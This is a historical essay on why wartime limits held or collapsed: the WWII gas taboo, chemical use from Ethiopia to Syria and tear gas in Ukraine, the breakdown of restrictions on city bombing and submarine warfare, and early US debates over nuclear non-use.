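Britain twice considered breaking the rule. In the summer of 1940, when Britain expected a German invasion, the head of the army, General Sir John Dill, proposed using gas against the landing force. He wrote that Britain should not hesitate over means when its existence was at stake (von Hippel 2022). The Scottish newspaper The Herald reports that one of Dill's subordinates, Major General Henderson, was appalled. Henderson replied that if Britain started gas warfare, some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won".

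Churchill took Dill's side and demanded faster production. Yet by late September he was telling his staff, "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply", a line in the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940). The invasion never came, so nobody knows whether he would have used gas first. Henderson's protest shows that some officers felt something like a taboo, but Churchill had to decide, and his first reaction suggests that the taboo would not have stopped him.

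There is better evidence from July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London and the government expected larger rockets to follow. On 6 July Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to study the use of gas "in cold blood". He called it absurd to consider morality, since everybody had used gas in the previous war and now bombed cities, which people had once regarded as forbidden. If Britain did "drench" Germany with gas, he wanted it done "one hundred per cent". *Churchill and Gas* (Lewis, 2013) quotes his reasoning that the Germans had held back only because they feared retaliation, and that whatever was bad for them must be good for Britain.

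The staff took the request seriously. Britain alone made more than 40,000 tons of mustard gas during the war, and the chiefs outlined a single strike by all British and American long-range bombers, using phosgene on twenty German cities or mustard gas on sixty. But they advised against it because they expected Germany to retaliate at once, mainly against London. In France, they thought gas might help to break the German defences, but it could also slow the Allied advance and damage relations with the population. They also warned that Germany might make Allied prisoners work in contaminated areas.

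Britain could drop far more gas on Germany than it would receive in return, but General Hastings Ismay, one of Churchill's closest military advisers, thought the German authorities could control a population under gas attack and doubted that the British government could. The chiefs of staff expected people to resent a gas attack if they learned that their own leaders could have avoided it. Churchill gave way on 29 July, though he was "not at all convinced", and complained that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

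Lewis, a British member of parliament who wrote a study of 1940s military planning, concludes that mutual deterrence was entirely responsible and that the Protocol had virtually no effect. He notes that the staff left morality out of their report. The documents mostly support him on the leaders' motives. But the chiefs were not sure that Londoners, who had endured years of bombing without turning on their government, would bear gas in the same way. If the chiefs were right to doubt this, the public's horror of gas meant that the threat of even a small retaliation was enough to deter the side with the larger stock. The taboo could then have mattered a good deal to the prime minister's decision, even though he laughed at it.

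The staff's reasoning also fits the idea that "no gas" had no workable substitute. In Schmidt's account, they expected any first use of gas, whether on German cities or on the battlefield in France, to bring German retaliation against London. They did not propose a narrower rule in the hope that Germany would observe it.

Lack of preparation explains much less in 1944 than in 1940, when stocks were low. Schmidt argues that it would not have stopped the Allies in 1944 if the military situation had required gas. But he doubts that they could have carried out the attack they described, and suggests that the chiefs may have exaggerated their readiness to satisfy Churchill while arguing against using gas. He makes clear that this is a guess. If it is right, the chiefs' own reluctance mattered more than their report shows.

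### What Hitler believed about Allied gas

Germany had nerve agents, which kill in very small amounts through the lungs or the skin, and the Allies knew nothing about them. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben, discovered the first, tabun, in December 1936 while looking for insecticides. Two years later he made sarin, which was ten times as toxic. Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann were among those who urged Hitler to use the new agents.

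Von Hippel describes a discussion about gas in May 1943 between Hitler, his armaments minister Albert Speer, and Otto Ambros, the IG Farben chemist responsible for building the factory for the nerve agent tabun. Ambros advised against a first strike because the Allies could make more gas. Hitler answered that this might be true of the older kinds, but that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros then persuaded him that the Allies also knew about tabun and could outproduce Germany in nerve agents too.

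Ambros was wrong. American journals had stopped publishing on related chemicals, and he may have taken the silence as a sign of secret weapons work, but the censors were blocking papers on the insecticide DDT, which the Germans already knew about. Von Hippel draws on the record of the Nuremberg trials, where Ambros was a defendant and had reason to present himself as having urged caution. But if the story is even roughly true, Hitler held back partly because of a mistake, and better German intelligence would have weakened that restraint.

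Hitler had other reasons to hold back. In a broadcast of 10 May 1942, Churchill promised to treat a gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on Britain and to answer it from the air over Germany. Allied bombers could carry out that threat more easily with each year of the war. German experts also judged that gas would add little to the V-2 rocket. Iddon writes in *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen* that Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, said at Nuremberg that the army depended heavily on horses, which a gas war would have crippled.

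Some writers mention that mustard gas temporarily blinded Hitler in 1918. The experience may have made him wary of gas as a weapon, but his regime murdered Jews with poison gas, so it plainly had no general objection to killing people that way.

Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for the last months of the war. A government that expects to be destroyed has little future to protect, so restraint in a repeated game should fail at that point. In April 1945 British intelligence thought Hitler might order the use of gas "recklessly" at the very end, but he never did. The same assessment described Germany as unprepared for gas warfare by then, so inability may explain the final weeks better than restraint does.

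### Enemies who could not reply

Italy and Japan did use gas in these years, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Italy at first denied its gas attacks in Ethiopia, and reports that it had used gas bombs on civilians and hospital patients led to calls for League of Nations sanctions.

Japan's conduct is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because one government followed different rules for different enemies. The army had been making gas secretly since 1929 and used it extensively in China, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. In July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved a request to let the commander in southern China use it. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, a French colony, the army's chief of staff explicitly forbade gas. A passage that Far Outliers reprints in *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare*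 (2005) attributes the change to fear of Western retaliation, but it says "presumably", so this is an inference from the timing and not from a document that gives the reason. Still, neither the taboo nor unreadiness explains well why the rule changed with the enemy.

The comparison also qualifies the argument about simplicity. For years Japan used some gas in one theatre and none in another, and that division held. A limit that allows some gas can apparently hold if it follows a boundary as obvious as the one between one enemy and another.

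Allies could not easily provide the threat of retaliation that China lacked. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Bulletin (1942) reproduced a poster with President Roosevelt's warning that if Japan persisted in using gas against China, America would retaliate "in kind and in full measure". The warning did not stop all further use, and America did not retaliate. Schmidt writes that Allied intelligence knew of the Japanese attacks. In *Holding Their Breath*, a EuropeNow review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy, the historian Richard Overy agrees with her that retaliation required solid proof that the enemy was using gas as an approved tactic. He says the Allies had no such proof for China.

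#### The Pacific in 1945

By 1945 the United States was the power that could use gas with little fear of retaliation. It had not ratified the Protocol, and its forces were suffering heavy casualties in attacks on fortified islands held by Japanese troops. In 1944 scientists at Porton Down, Britain's chemical warfare establishment, had concluded that mustard gas had "big potential" against such garrisons. In the summer of 1945 American planners discussed using gas on the islands and in the invasion of Japan itself.

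Fear of retaliation alone does not explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan in 1945. Several other things stood in the way. Roosevelt had committed the country to using gas only in retaliation, though he died in April. The invasion plans called for far more gas than existed. Moon's *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* (1996) emphasises that American policy also had to fit with that of its allies, but notes that conduct sometimes conflicted with the declared policy. Japan then surrendered in August, before the invasion could take place.

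It is therefore impossible to say whether a taboo would have survived the landings. American bombers killed about 80,000 people in Tokyo in one night and then destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, so general concern for civilians was not what kept gas in storage. Overy finds the contrast between gas and bombing strange. He notes that fear of retaliation did not stop the bombing of cities, and says the origins of the particular dread of gas "are not entirely clear". That unexplained difference is the best evidence for something like Price's taboo.

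### From Yemen to the Syrian red line

After 1945 the pattern of Ethiopia and China repeated itself. Iddon points out that Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s against royalist forces who had none. In its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, Iraq inflicted some 50,000 chemical casualties. Iran started its own programme in 1983, but there is no firm evidence that it ever replied in kind. In 1991, when Iraq faced the United States and a vague American threat of devastating retaliation, it did not use its gas. These cases are consistent with the evidence from the Second World War, though they are too few to prove a rule and Iraq had other reasons for caution in 1991.

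The Syrian civil war tested whether an outside power could protect people who had no gas of their own. In August 2012 President Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons there would cross a red line and change his calculations about intervening. On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Obama prepared air strikes, but the British parliament voted against joining them, and he decided to ask Congress for approval. Before Congress voted, the United States and Russia agreed on a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans making and storing such weapons as well as using them, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

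The agreement probably removed much more of the stockpile than air strikes would have destroyed, so critics oversimplify when they treat the episode as the standard example of an empty threat. But the agreement did not restore the limit. Syrian forces later used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that no disarmament deal could remove from the country, and in April 2017 they used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun. President Trump responded to that attack with missiles within days, but chemical attacks continued into 2018.

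Obama's red line on Syria's use of gas was weaker than a threat from the victim would have been, because Syria could doubt that Americans would fight over an attack on somebody else, and Obama needed to persuade legislators who doubted it too. He had also left open how much gas would cross the line and what the penalty would be.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the 1993 convention, under which states promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons. The Trench contrasts this promise with the old reservations to the Geneva Protocol, most of which governments have since withdrawn. A state must now keep the rule even when its enemy breaks it, so the law no longer allows the retaliation with chemical weapons on which the Protocol depended. The convention also forbids riot-control agents as a method of warfare, although police may use them.

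The treaty's watchdog, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has confirmed several times that tear gas was present at the front in Ukraine. In its first report, the OPCW (2024) wrote that two laboratories had separately found the tear gas CS in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. In February 2025 it reported CS in all the grenades collected after three further incidents, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Ukraine (2025) cited a third report, from June, in a statement to the organisation. The reports did not establish who had used the grenades. The OPCW's mandate was to determine whether they were at the front and "never to look at where the grenades came from", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

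In November 2026 Ukraine tried to fill that gap by circulating an investigation of the first incident, near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes the investigation as the first to link CS to the Russian military. The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel to conclude that a Russian drone had dropped the grenade. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), the OPCW found the Ukrainian procedures consistent with its own standards but did not itself attribute the attack. Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian colonel as a suspect in a series of at least seven such attacks. According to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*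 (2026), Russia's envoy said that the report relied on a fabricated Telegram post.

On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop its alleged use of riot control agents. Ukraine counts more than 14,000 cases since 2022, according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* (2026), a Reuters story in Dunya News. That would be about eight a day. Laboratories identified the gas at Illinka within two months, but the Ukrainian report blaming Russian forces took more than two years.

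The evidence that more dangerous agents have been used is weaker. In 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a gas used in the First World War, and the Kremlin denied the accusation. Russia has made the same charge against Ukraine over two incidents in January and April 2026, according to the Russian state news site Vesti.ru. The OPCW's laboratory findings at Illinka and in the three later incidents concern CS, so they support neither accusation.

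### Does tear gas reopen the problem of "some gas"?

The convention separates lawful from unlawful tear gas by purpose, so an army can hold the same grenades that police use, and the use of a single grenade is too small an event to provoke a strong response. The effects on a battlefield can still be serious. Reuters cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use the agent to drive soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them in the open. The First World War is a worrying precedent, because the 1899 ban did not cover irritants, among other gaps, and the armies ended up using mustard gas.

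The norm against chemical weapons may be sturdier than RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* suggests. American forces used large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam and did not go on to lethal gas. Ukraine says that its troops use no riot-control agents, so by its own account thousands of Russian violations have not led it to retaliate in kind. And whereas German newspapers defended the use of chlorine at Ypres as lawful, Russia denies using banned munitions at all, which suggests that it expects others to care about the violations.

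Neither Vietnam nor Ukraine shows that the line between tear gas and lethal gas would hold in a war where both sides had lethal gas and used tear gas. Soldiers in a gas cloud would have to decide within minutes what was in it, a question that took laboratories two months to answer at Illinka.

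## Why did the limits on bombing cities and sinking merchant ships collapse?

Before the war, governments had condemned the bombing of civilians and the sinking of merchant ships without warning, much as they had condemned gas. But by October 1939 German submarines were largely ignoring the rules on attacking British merchant ships, and by September 1940 Britain and Germany were bombing each other's capitals. The ban on gas ruled out a whole weapon, while these limits only restricted how crews used theirs. Bombers were allowed to attack a factory but not the houses around it, and submarines could sink a merchant ship only after making sure that the people on board were safe. Crews often could not do much damage while obeying these rules, and some of their commanders had never wanted the rules.

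### The rules for aircraft

In 1899 the Hague conference that restricted gas shells also imposed a five-year ban on dropping projectiles from balloons. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the ban to uncertainty about a new machine that could cross the battle lines and hit undefended cities. Nobody thought that a projectile dropped from a balloon would hurt more than one fired from a cannon. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but Germany and France did not sign the renewal. That conference also prohibited attacks "by whatever means" on undefended towns. During the First World War, Germany carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain. Air attacks killed about 1,400 people there.

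The most detailed attempt at a code was the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which jurists drafted in 1923. The rules prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets. If a crew could not hit such a target without bombing the population indiscriminately, the aircraft had to "abstain from bombardment". But near the front line, crews could bomb a town if they had good reason to think the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No government adopted the rules. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously passed a shorter version. It said that intentional bombing of civilians was illegal and that airmen must aim at identifiable military targets and not hit nearby civilians through negligence.

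On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked every government that might join the fighting to promise publicly not to bomb civilians or "unfortified cities", as long as its opponents observed the same rule. Britain, France and Germany all accepted. So the limit on bombing, like the limit on gas, began as a public and reciprocal promise. But each government could still decide for itself what counted as a military target and how many civilian deaths around one were acceptable.

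### From Warsaw to the Blitz

Germany was already bombing Polish towns when it accepted Roosevelt's request. Its heaviest raid on Warsaw came on 25 September, shortly before the city surrendered. The German government argued that the 1907 rule did not protect Warsaw because the city had defences. Historians still disagree about whether the raid was a lawful attack on a defended city. Scharre and Lamberth think it mattered more that Poland could hardly retaliate. Its only air attack on Germany was against a factory at Ohlau.

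Germany treated Britain much more carefully. Hitler forbade air attacks even on British warships unless Britain attacked first, because he did not want to provoke an air war. Britain bombed German warships but not targets on land. In March 1940 a German raid on the fleet at Scapa Flow, in Scotland, killed a civilian on shore. Britain responded by bombing a seaplane base on the German island of Sylt, and neither side escalated further.

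Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, describe these months as a period of mutual deterrence. People everywhere believed bombers could suddenly wreck cities and kill enormous numbers of civilians, so each side was afraid to strike first.

The limit on bombing cities began to collapse in May 1940. On 10 May Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, and Churchill became prime minister. On the night of 11 May British bombers hit the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly without the government's approval. On 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while its garrison was negotiating a surrender. About 1,000 people died, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000. The next day the British cabinet authorised a bombing offensive against industrial and transport targets in Germany. Scharre and Lamberth write that Rotterdam changed the British calculation. The attack may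 have been decisive, but the cabinet had already been debating such raids daily, and British bombers had already hit Mönchengladbach.

Germany did not retaliate. Its security service reported the raids, but Hitler reportedly assumed that somebody in Britain had panicked under the strain of the battle in France, or that the British air force had acted on its own (Legro 1994, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*). During the summer, British bombers attacked oil plants, railways and factories in more than a dozen German cities, and Germany began small raids on military and industrial targets in Britain. On 1 August Hitler ordered an intensified air campaign against the British air force and aircraft industry. He kept London off limits and reserved for himself the decision to order "terror attacks" as reprisals.

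On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers looking for an aircraft factory at Rochester and oil tanks at Thameshaven, about twenty miles east of London, flew too far and bombed London itself. The raid did light damage and killed four people. Hitler was furious, and the air force punished the crews by transferring them to the infantry. Churchill demanded retaliation, and the next night Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. The bombers did little damage, but more raids followed. In a speech on 4 September, Hitler promised that if the British attacked German cities on a large scale, "we will eradicate their cities". On 7 September the German air force began the Blitz, a bombing campaign that hit London on 57 consecutive nights and killed more than 40,000 people in Britain by the following May.

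### Did a navigation error cause the Blitz?

The political scientist George Quester, in *Deterrence Before Hiroshima* (1966), interpreted these months as a tacit bargain in which each side held back from bombing the other's cities because it expected the same in return. In his view, the bargain broke down after the German crews lost their way. Scharre and Lamberth similarly attribute the escalation to "accident, miscalculation, and emotion." In their account, each government believed it was retaliating, and neither decided that escalation would serve its interests.

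The historian Richard Overy gives the error a much smaller part in *The Bombing War* (2013). He dates the change to May 1940, when Britain chose to bomb targets in German towns and accepted that its bombs would hit civilians. He also argues that the attack on London was the next stage of a German campaign to prepare for an invasion, and that Hitler called it retaliation largely for propaganda. Harrison and Voth's chronology supports him, since they find that each side was already raiding the other's towns by the time of the Battle of Britain. On 15 August, nine days before the error, German aircraft hit Croydon, on the southern edge of London, and killed more than 60 people.

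Churchill's own conduct also counts against a pure accident. On 20 July he asked about bombing Berlin and gave 1 September as a planning date. He wanted to be able to respond if Germany bombed London, but Legro thinks the date suggests that he might not have waited for that. He also had good reason to suspect a mistake on 24 August, since twelve aircraft were far too few for a deliberate attack on the largest city in Europe. (The stronger claim, that Britain knew from intercepted messages that Hitler had forbidden raids on London, rests on one uncorroborated interview.)

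Quester thought Churchill had a motive for responding with a raid on Berlin. German attacks were wearing down Fighter Command's airfields and aircraft, on which Britain's defence depended, and a raid on Berlin might provoke Germany into bombing London instead. Germany more or less did so, which makes the theory attractive in hindsight, but Legro finds little direct evidence for it. Frederick Sallagar, another historian of the escalation, pointed out that Fighter Command was not yet in serious trouble on 24 August. Its worst period came about two weeks later.

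The two accounts are easier to reconcile if there were two limits. The promise to attack only military targets had been weakening since May, when Britain began raids that regularly hit civilians. A narrower limit, against bombing London or Berlin, lasted until late August. Legro treats it as a separate restriction, and it was the better focal point because everybody could tell whether either capital had been bombed. The error ended this narrower limit. It probably affected the timing more than the outcome, because Churchill was already planning to bomb Berlin and the German air force was bombing closer and closer to London.

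### Why "military targets only" was a weak line

The promise of 1939 depended on a distinction between military targets and civilians that looked different to the attacker and to the people being bombed. Refineries, railway stations, ports and arms factories stood in or beside cities, and their workers lived next to them. A raid on a factory could kill ten civilians or a thousand and still be a raid on a factory, so no number of deaths clearly showed that the limit had been broken. A government whose houses were hit could not tell whether the enemy had aimed at the houses or at the railway yard beyond them, and it had good reason to assume it was the houses.

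The 1923 rules were meant to balance military need against danger to civilians, and Scharre and Lamberth think the result was too complicated for governments to follow in wartime. The rules relied on crews to estimate how many civilians they might kill and on enemies to trust those estimates, and better drafting would not have solved this problem.

Crews were also unable to do what the rule required. In daylight they had some chance of finding a factory, but German fighters shot them down. On 18 December 1939, Britain lost more than half of a formation of 22 bombers near the German coast. The bombers then began flying at night, when, according to Harrison and Voth, they could hit nothing smaller than a city.

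The Butt report of August 1941 showed how bad the problem was. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had asked a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, to compare the crews' claims with more than 600 photographs their aircraft had taken while bombing in June and July. When a crew believed they had attacked the target, he checked whether their aircraft had been within five miles of it.

| Raids | Aircraft within five miles of the target |
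|---|---|
| All raids | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

These figures overstate the bombers' accuracy because they leave out the crews, about a third of those that set out, that did not claim to have attacked the target. Of all the aircraft that took off, only about one in five came within five miles of it. A circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles, while even a large factory covers perhaps a quarter of a square mile. An order to bomb a factory in the Ruhr therefore meant, in practice, scattering bombs over the region's towns and fields.

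Britain responded to the report by changing the target to suit the accuracy of its bombers rather than giving up the raids. In February 1942 it directed Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of the civilian population, especially industrial workers. Air Marshal Arthur Harris, who took command that month, favoured attacks on whole cities that would destroy workers' homes. By the end of the war the Allies had dropped more than 25 times as many tons of bombs on Germany as Germany had dropped on Britain.

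Gas was easier for governments to control than bombing. Scharre and Lamberth point out that leaders could keep gas in central stores, so using it required a decision from above. Bombers flew every night, and tired crews decided in the dark where to release their bombs.

Fear of retaliation may also have weakened as the raids went on. Before the war both sides expected bombing to be catastrophic, but the first raids were minor. Each government learned that its people could endure the raids the enemy could then carry out, and at about the same time that its own bombs achieved little. Neither side learned anything similar about gas, because neither used it on the other's cities.

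### Why submarines could not follow the rules

The rules for submarines were much clearer than those for aircraft. They came from an older body of custom called prize law. A warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to treat the crew of a merchant ship as civilians. It could stop a merchant ship and search it for contraband, meaning goods that would help the enemy's war effort. It could then seize the ship or, in some circumstances, sink it after getting the people on board to safety. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied these rules to submarines, and the main naval powers, including Britain and Germany, reaffirmed them in the London Protocol of 1936. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the passengers, crew and ship's papers were in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was calm enough and land or another ship was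 near. The only exceptions were ships that refused to stop or resisted a search.

A large surface warship could follow this procedure fairly easily, because it had the guns to enforce an order and room for prisoners. A submarine depended on staying hidden, but to stop and search a ship it had to surface, where a single shell or a collision could sink it. It had no cabins for rescued sailors and few men to spare to sail a captured ship into port. The longer it waited on the surface while people climbed into boats, the more time aircraft or destroyers had to respond to a radio call.

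One British submarine missed a chance to sink a German liner because her captain obeyed the rules. On 12 December 1939 HMS *Salmon* sighted the *Bremen* from about 2,000 yards, close enough to torpedo her without warning. The captain surfaced and signalled the liner to stop, but a German aircraft appeared and the *Salmon* had to dive and let the *Bremen* go. The captain wrote in his report that he had considered himself bound by international law.

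The rules also became more dangerous for submarines to follow because merchant ships could defend themselves. Before the First World War, Britain began to arm its merchant ships, and Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, assured Parliament that the guns were purely defensive. But the navy's instructions allowed captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile and to fire on one that was pursuing them, even if it had not yet attacked. Each of these precautions was reasonable for a country that feared for its food supply, but together they gave submarine captains a strong reason not to surface. Germany mostly followed prize law in the first months of the war. After Britain closed the North Sea, Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone in February 1915 and began sinking ships there without warning. American protests after the sinking of the liner *Lusitania*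 brought back some restraint for a time, but Germany abandoned it completely in January 1917.

The limits on sinking merchant ships collapsed faster in the Second World War. Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the rules because he hoped to avoid a long war with Britain and any war with the United States. On the first evening of war with Britain, a German captain sank the liner *Athenia* anyway. Britain took the sinking for a deliberate breach and adopted defensive measures, some of which, in Legro's judgement, violated the spirit of the London Protocol. German submariners then cited those measures to argue for unrestricted attacks. In a paper of 22 September, the German naval staff suggested silently permitting attacks on darkened ships in areas where only British vessels sailed, with captains writing in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who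 commanded the submarines, later testified that the navy had never issued this as an order. By October Germany was largely ignoring the rules in its attacks on British shipping. Britain did not begin attacking German shipping in the same way until the spring of 1940.

Germany also had far more to lose than Britain by following the London rules. The British surface fleet quickly cleared most German merchant ships from the oceans, so Britain gave up little by restricting its submarines. Germany had no comparable fleet and relied mainly on submarines to cut off British supplies, so keeping the rules would have meant giving up most of the value of its best weapon against Britain. Over the whole war the Allies and neutral countries lost 21.5 million tons of shipping to enemy action, about three quarters of it to submarines, and more than 30,000 merchant seamen died.

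### Was it the culture of the armed forces?

The two sides broke the rules at different times, and the rules' practical difficulty does not explain why. The London Protocol bound both navies, but Germany broke it about half a year before Britain did. Britain escalated first in the air, and Germany ignored the first raids. Legro built his book *Cooperation under Fire* around this puzzle. He compares submarine warfare, bombing and gas in the same war between the same enemies, and tests three competing explanations: strategic advantage, legal norms and the culture of the armed forces.

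If strategic advantage decides whether limits hold, a government should break a limit when it expects to gain from doing so and keep it when it expects to lose. This explains much of the restraint on gas but less of what happened with bombing and submarine warfare. On 7 May 1940 Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany was stronger in the air, yet within days Britain had begun to bomb while Germany held back. At sea, Germany entered the war with 26 ocean-going submarines, of which only about a third could be on patrol at once. Dönitz thought he needed 300. Germany still broke the rules early, which brought it a few easy sinkings and damaged Hitler's hopes of keeping the conflict small.

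The strength of legal norms correctly predicts that the limit on gas would outlast the limit on bombing, but not that the submarine rules would fail first. *Which Norms Matter?* (Legro, 1997) judges a norm's strength by how specific it is, how long it has survived challenges and how widely governments endorse it. By these standards, the submarine rules should have been the strongest of the three. They specified exactly what captains had to do, and both enemies had accepted them again only three years before the war. The limit on bombing should have been the weakest, since governments had never agreed on a treaty for it. The Geneva Protocol on gas fell in between, because it was clear but many parties had reserved the right to retaliate. But the submarine rules failed first, the limit on bombing followed within a year, and the limit on gas held.

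Legro's own explanation is organisational culture, a military service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. Officers plan, train and buy equipment for the kind of war they believe in, and they promote people who agree with them. In a crisis they offer political leaders the options they have prepared and interpret uncertain events in ways that favour those options. A service will treat an enemy's mistake as a deliberate attack and press for a response if the forbidden method fits its culture, but will play the incident down if the method doesn't fit.

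| Service | What it believed about fighting | What culture predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| German submarine arm | Submarines should attack trade aggressively | It breaks the limit | Largely unrestricted attacks by October 1939 |
| British navy | Battleships decide wars, and submarines should hunt warships | It keeps the limit | It kept the rules until spring 1940 |
| British air force | Bombing breaks the enemy's will to fight | It breaks the limit | Raids on Germany from May 1940, and on Berlin in August |
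| German air force | Aircraft should mainly support the army | It keeps the limit | No retaliation for the raids of May 1940 |
| German army | Fast movement wins, and gas slows it down | It keeps the limit | No gas against Britain |
| British army | Gas belongs to chemists and disrupts normal soldiering | It keeps the limit | No gas against Germany |

Hugh Trenchard, the British air force's first long-serving chief, taught that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to 1. Scharre and Lamberth find no evidence for that ratio. Trenchard kept officers who agreed with him and founded colleges that taught his doctrine. Churchill had doubted for years that terrorising civilians could win a war. After he became prime minister, air force officers pressed him to take the war to Germany, and their intelligence staff sent reports of large effects on German morale, which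 had little basis in fact. By 8 July 1940 Churchill was writing that he did "not see a way through" without an overwhelming bomber attack on Germany.

Legro tests his theory against seven wartime cases and finds that it fits all of them, while the best of three rival theories about accidental escalation fits three. This result should not carry much weight, because there are only seven cases and Legro both proposed the theory and decided what each rival would have predicted. Some of those decisions are debatable. For example, he says in the text that a theory of random accidents makes escalation equally likely in each of the submarine cases, but his summary table lists the same theory as predicting no escalation in two of them.

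The most common objection is that culture may only reflect a country's strategic position. Germany bordered its main enemies, so it needed aircraft that could help its army. Britain was an island, and after the fall of France it had no army on the continent, so bombers were almost its only way of attacking Germany. Legro replies that position alone cannot explain what the services believed. Until the late 1930s the British navy expected to fight Japan, which depended heavily on seaborne imports. Britain could not afford enough battleships for that war, yet its navy never seriously considered a cheaper submarine blockade. He adds that Britain could have used its bombers in 1940 against German invasion preparations or in the battle at sea. These replies are good on how the services prepared for war but weaker on the summer of 1940, when the fall of France and the air force's lobbying both pushed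 Churchill in the same direction, and the evidence cannot show how much each contributed.

Some critics question Legro's description of the services. The historian Williamson Murray argues that the German air force did take strategic bombing seriously. Legro accepts that some of its officers did, but says its orders consistently ranked such bombing below defeating the enemy's air force and supporting the army and navy. Still, the German air force bombed London for months once Hitler allowed it, which is surprising if it had no faith in bombing cities. Gas is also awkward for the theory, because an air force that wanted to break civilian morale might have welcomed it. Legro's explanation is that the service preferred to fill its aircraft with explosives and incendiaries and had left the development of gas to the army. That is plausible, but the theory could have explained a request for gas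 just as easily. A reviewer quoted by Legro's publisher praises the book but says it leaves open whose preferences count in making policy and where those preferences come from.

The American war against Japan is even harder to fit into the theory. Legro lists the United States with Britain among the countries whose navies neglected the submarine between the wars. Yet within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. American officers had not built their navy around attacks on trade, but they faced an island enemy that depended on imports, and their submarines, too, could not safely stop and search a ship. Culture seems to explain fairly well which side broke a limit first in the war between Britain and Germany, but not why so many navies with such different traditions abandoned the same rule once they were at war.

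## Why have nuclear weapons gone unused since 1945, and what do no-first-use pledges add?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of why the United States and the Soviet Union never used them on each other. But nuclear-armed states have also held back against enemies who had no nuclear weapons, whereas the restraint on gas broke down in Ethiopia, China and Yemen against enemies who could not retaliate in kind.

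### A limit that hardly existed at first

On 30 November 1950, days after Chinese troops attacked in force in Korea, a reporter asked President Truman whether the steps he was considering included the atomic bomb. According to the transcript at the Truman Library (1950), he answered that they included "every weapon that we have", and that using the bomb had always been under active consideration. He added that he did not want to use it, because it would kill people who had nothing to do with the aggression. He implied that the commander in the field would decide. Later that day the White House had to explain that only the president could authorise the bomb's use and that he had not done so.

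The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days of the press conference to argue against using the bomb. (*An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's 2005 Nobel lecture, places the visit too early, during the retreat to Pusan that summer.) Schelling could not recall anyone in Washington worrying that using the bomb in Korea would spoil a tradition of non-use, which hardly existed five years after Nagasaki.

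Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, wanted more freedom to use the bomb. In February 1953, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953), he suggested using tactical atomic weapons around Kaesong, a sanctuary of about 28 square miles that the armistice talks had created and that was now full of enemy troops. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviet Union had set atomic weapons apart from all others, and he wanted to break down this "false distinction". Eisenhower said that if allies objected, the United States might ask them to supply three or more divisions instead. At another meeting, according to the State Department's published records, he thought atomic weapons might be cheaper than conventional ones against the enemy's dugouts.

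In October, Dulles told the National Security Council that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Eisenhower was more cautious. He wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff to count on nuclear weapons in a general war but not in "minor affairs", and he thought that nothing would upset the world more than announcing a decision to use them. The policy paper that came out of these discussions still described nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Smith (1953) reported in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* that the State and Defense departments disagreed about what this meant.

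Allies were a serious obstacle. In December Dulles told the National Security Council that the British and French had shown "very stubborn resistance" to using atomic weapons automatically, even if the communists restarted the war in Korea. Churchill, who was prime minister again, expected worldwide revulsion, and the British people feared Soviet retaliation against their cities. But in his last talk with Eisenhower, Churchill seemed more worried about announcing such plans than about the plans themselves. In these discussions the American leaders treated the moral objection mainly as something other people felt and policy had to allow for.

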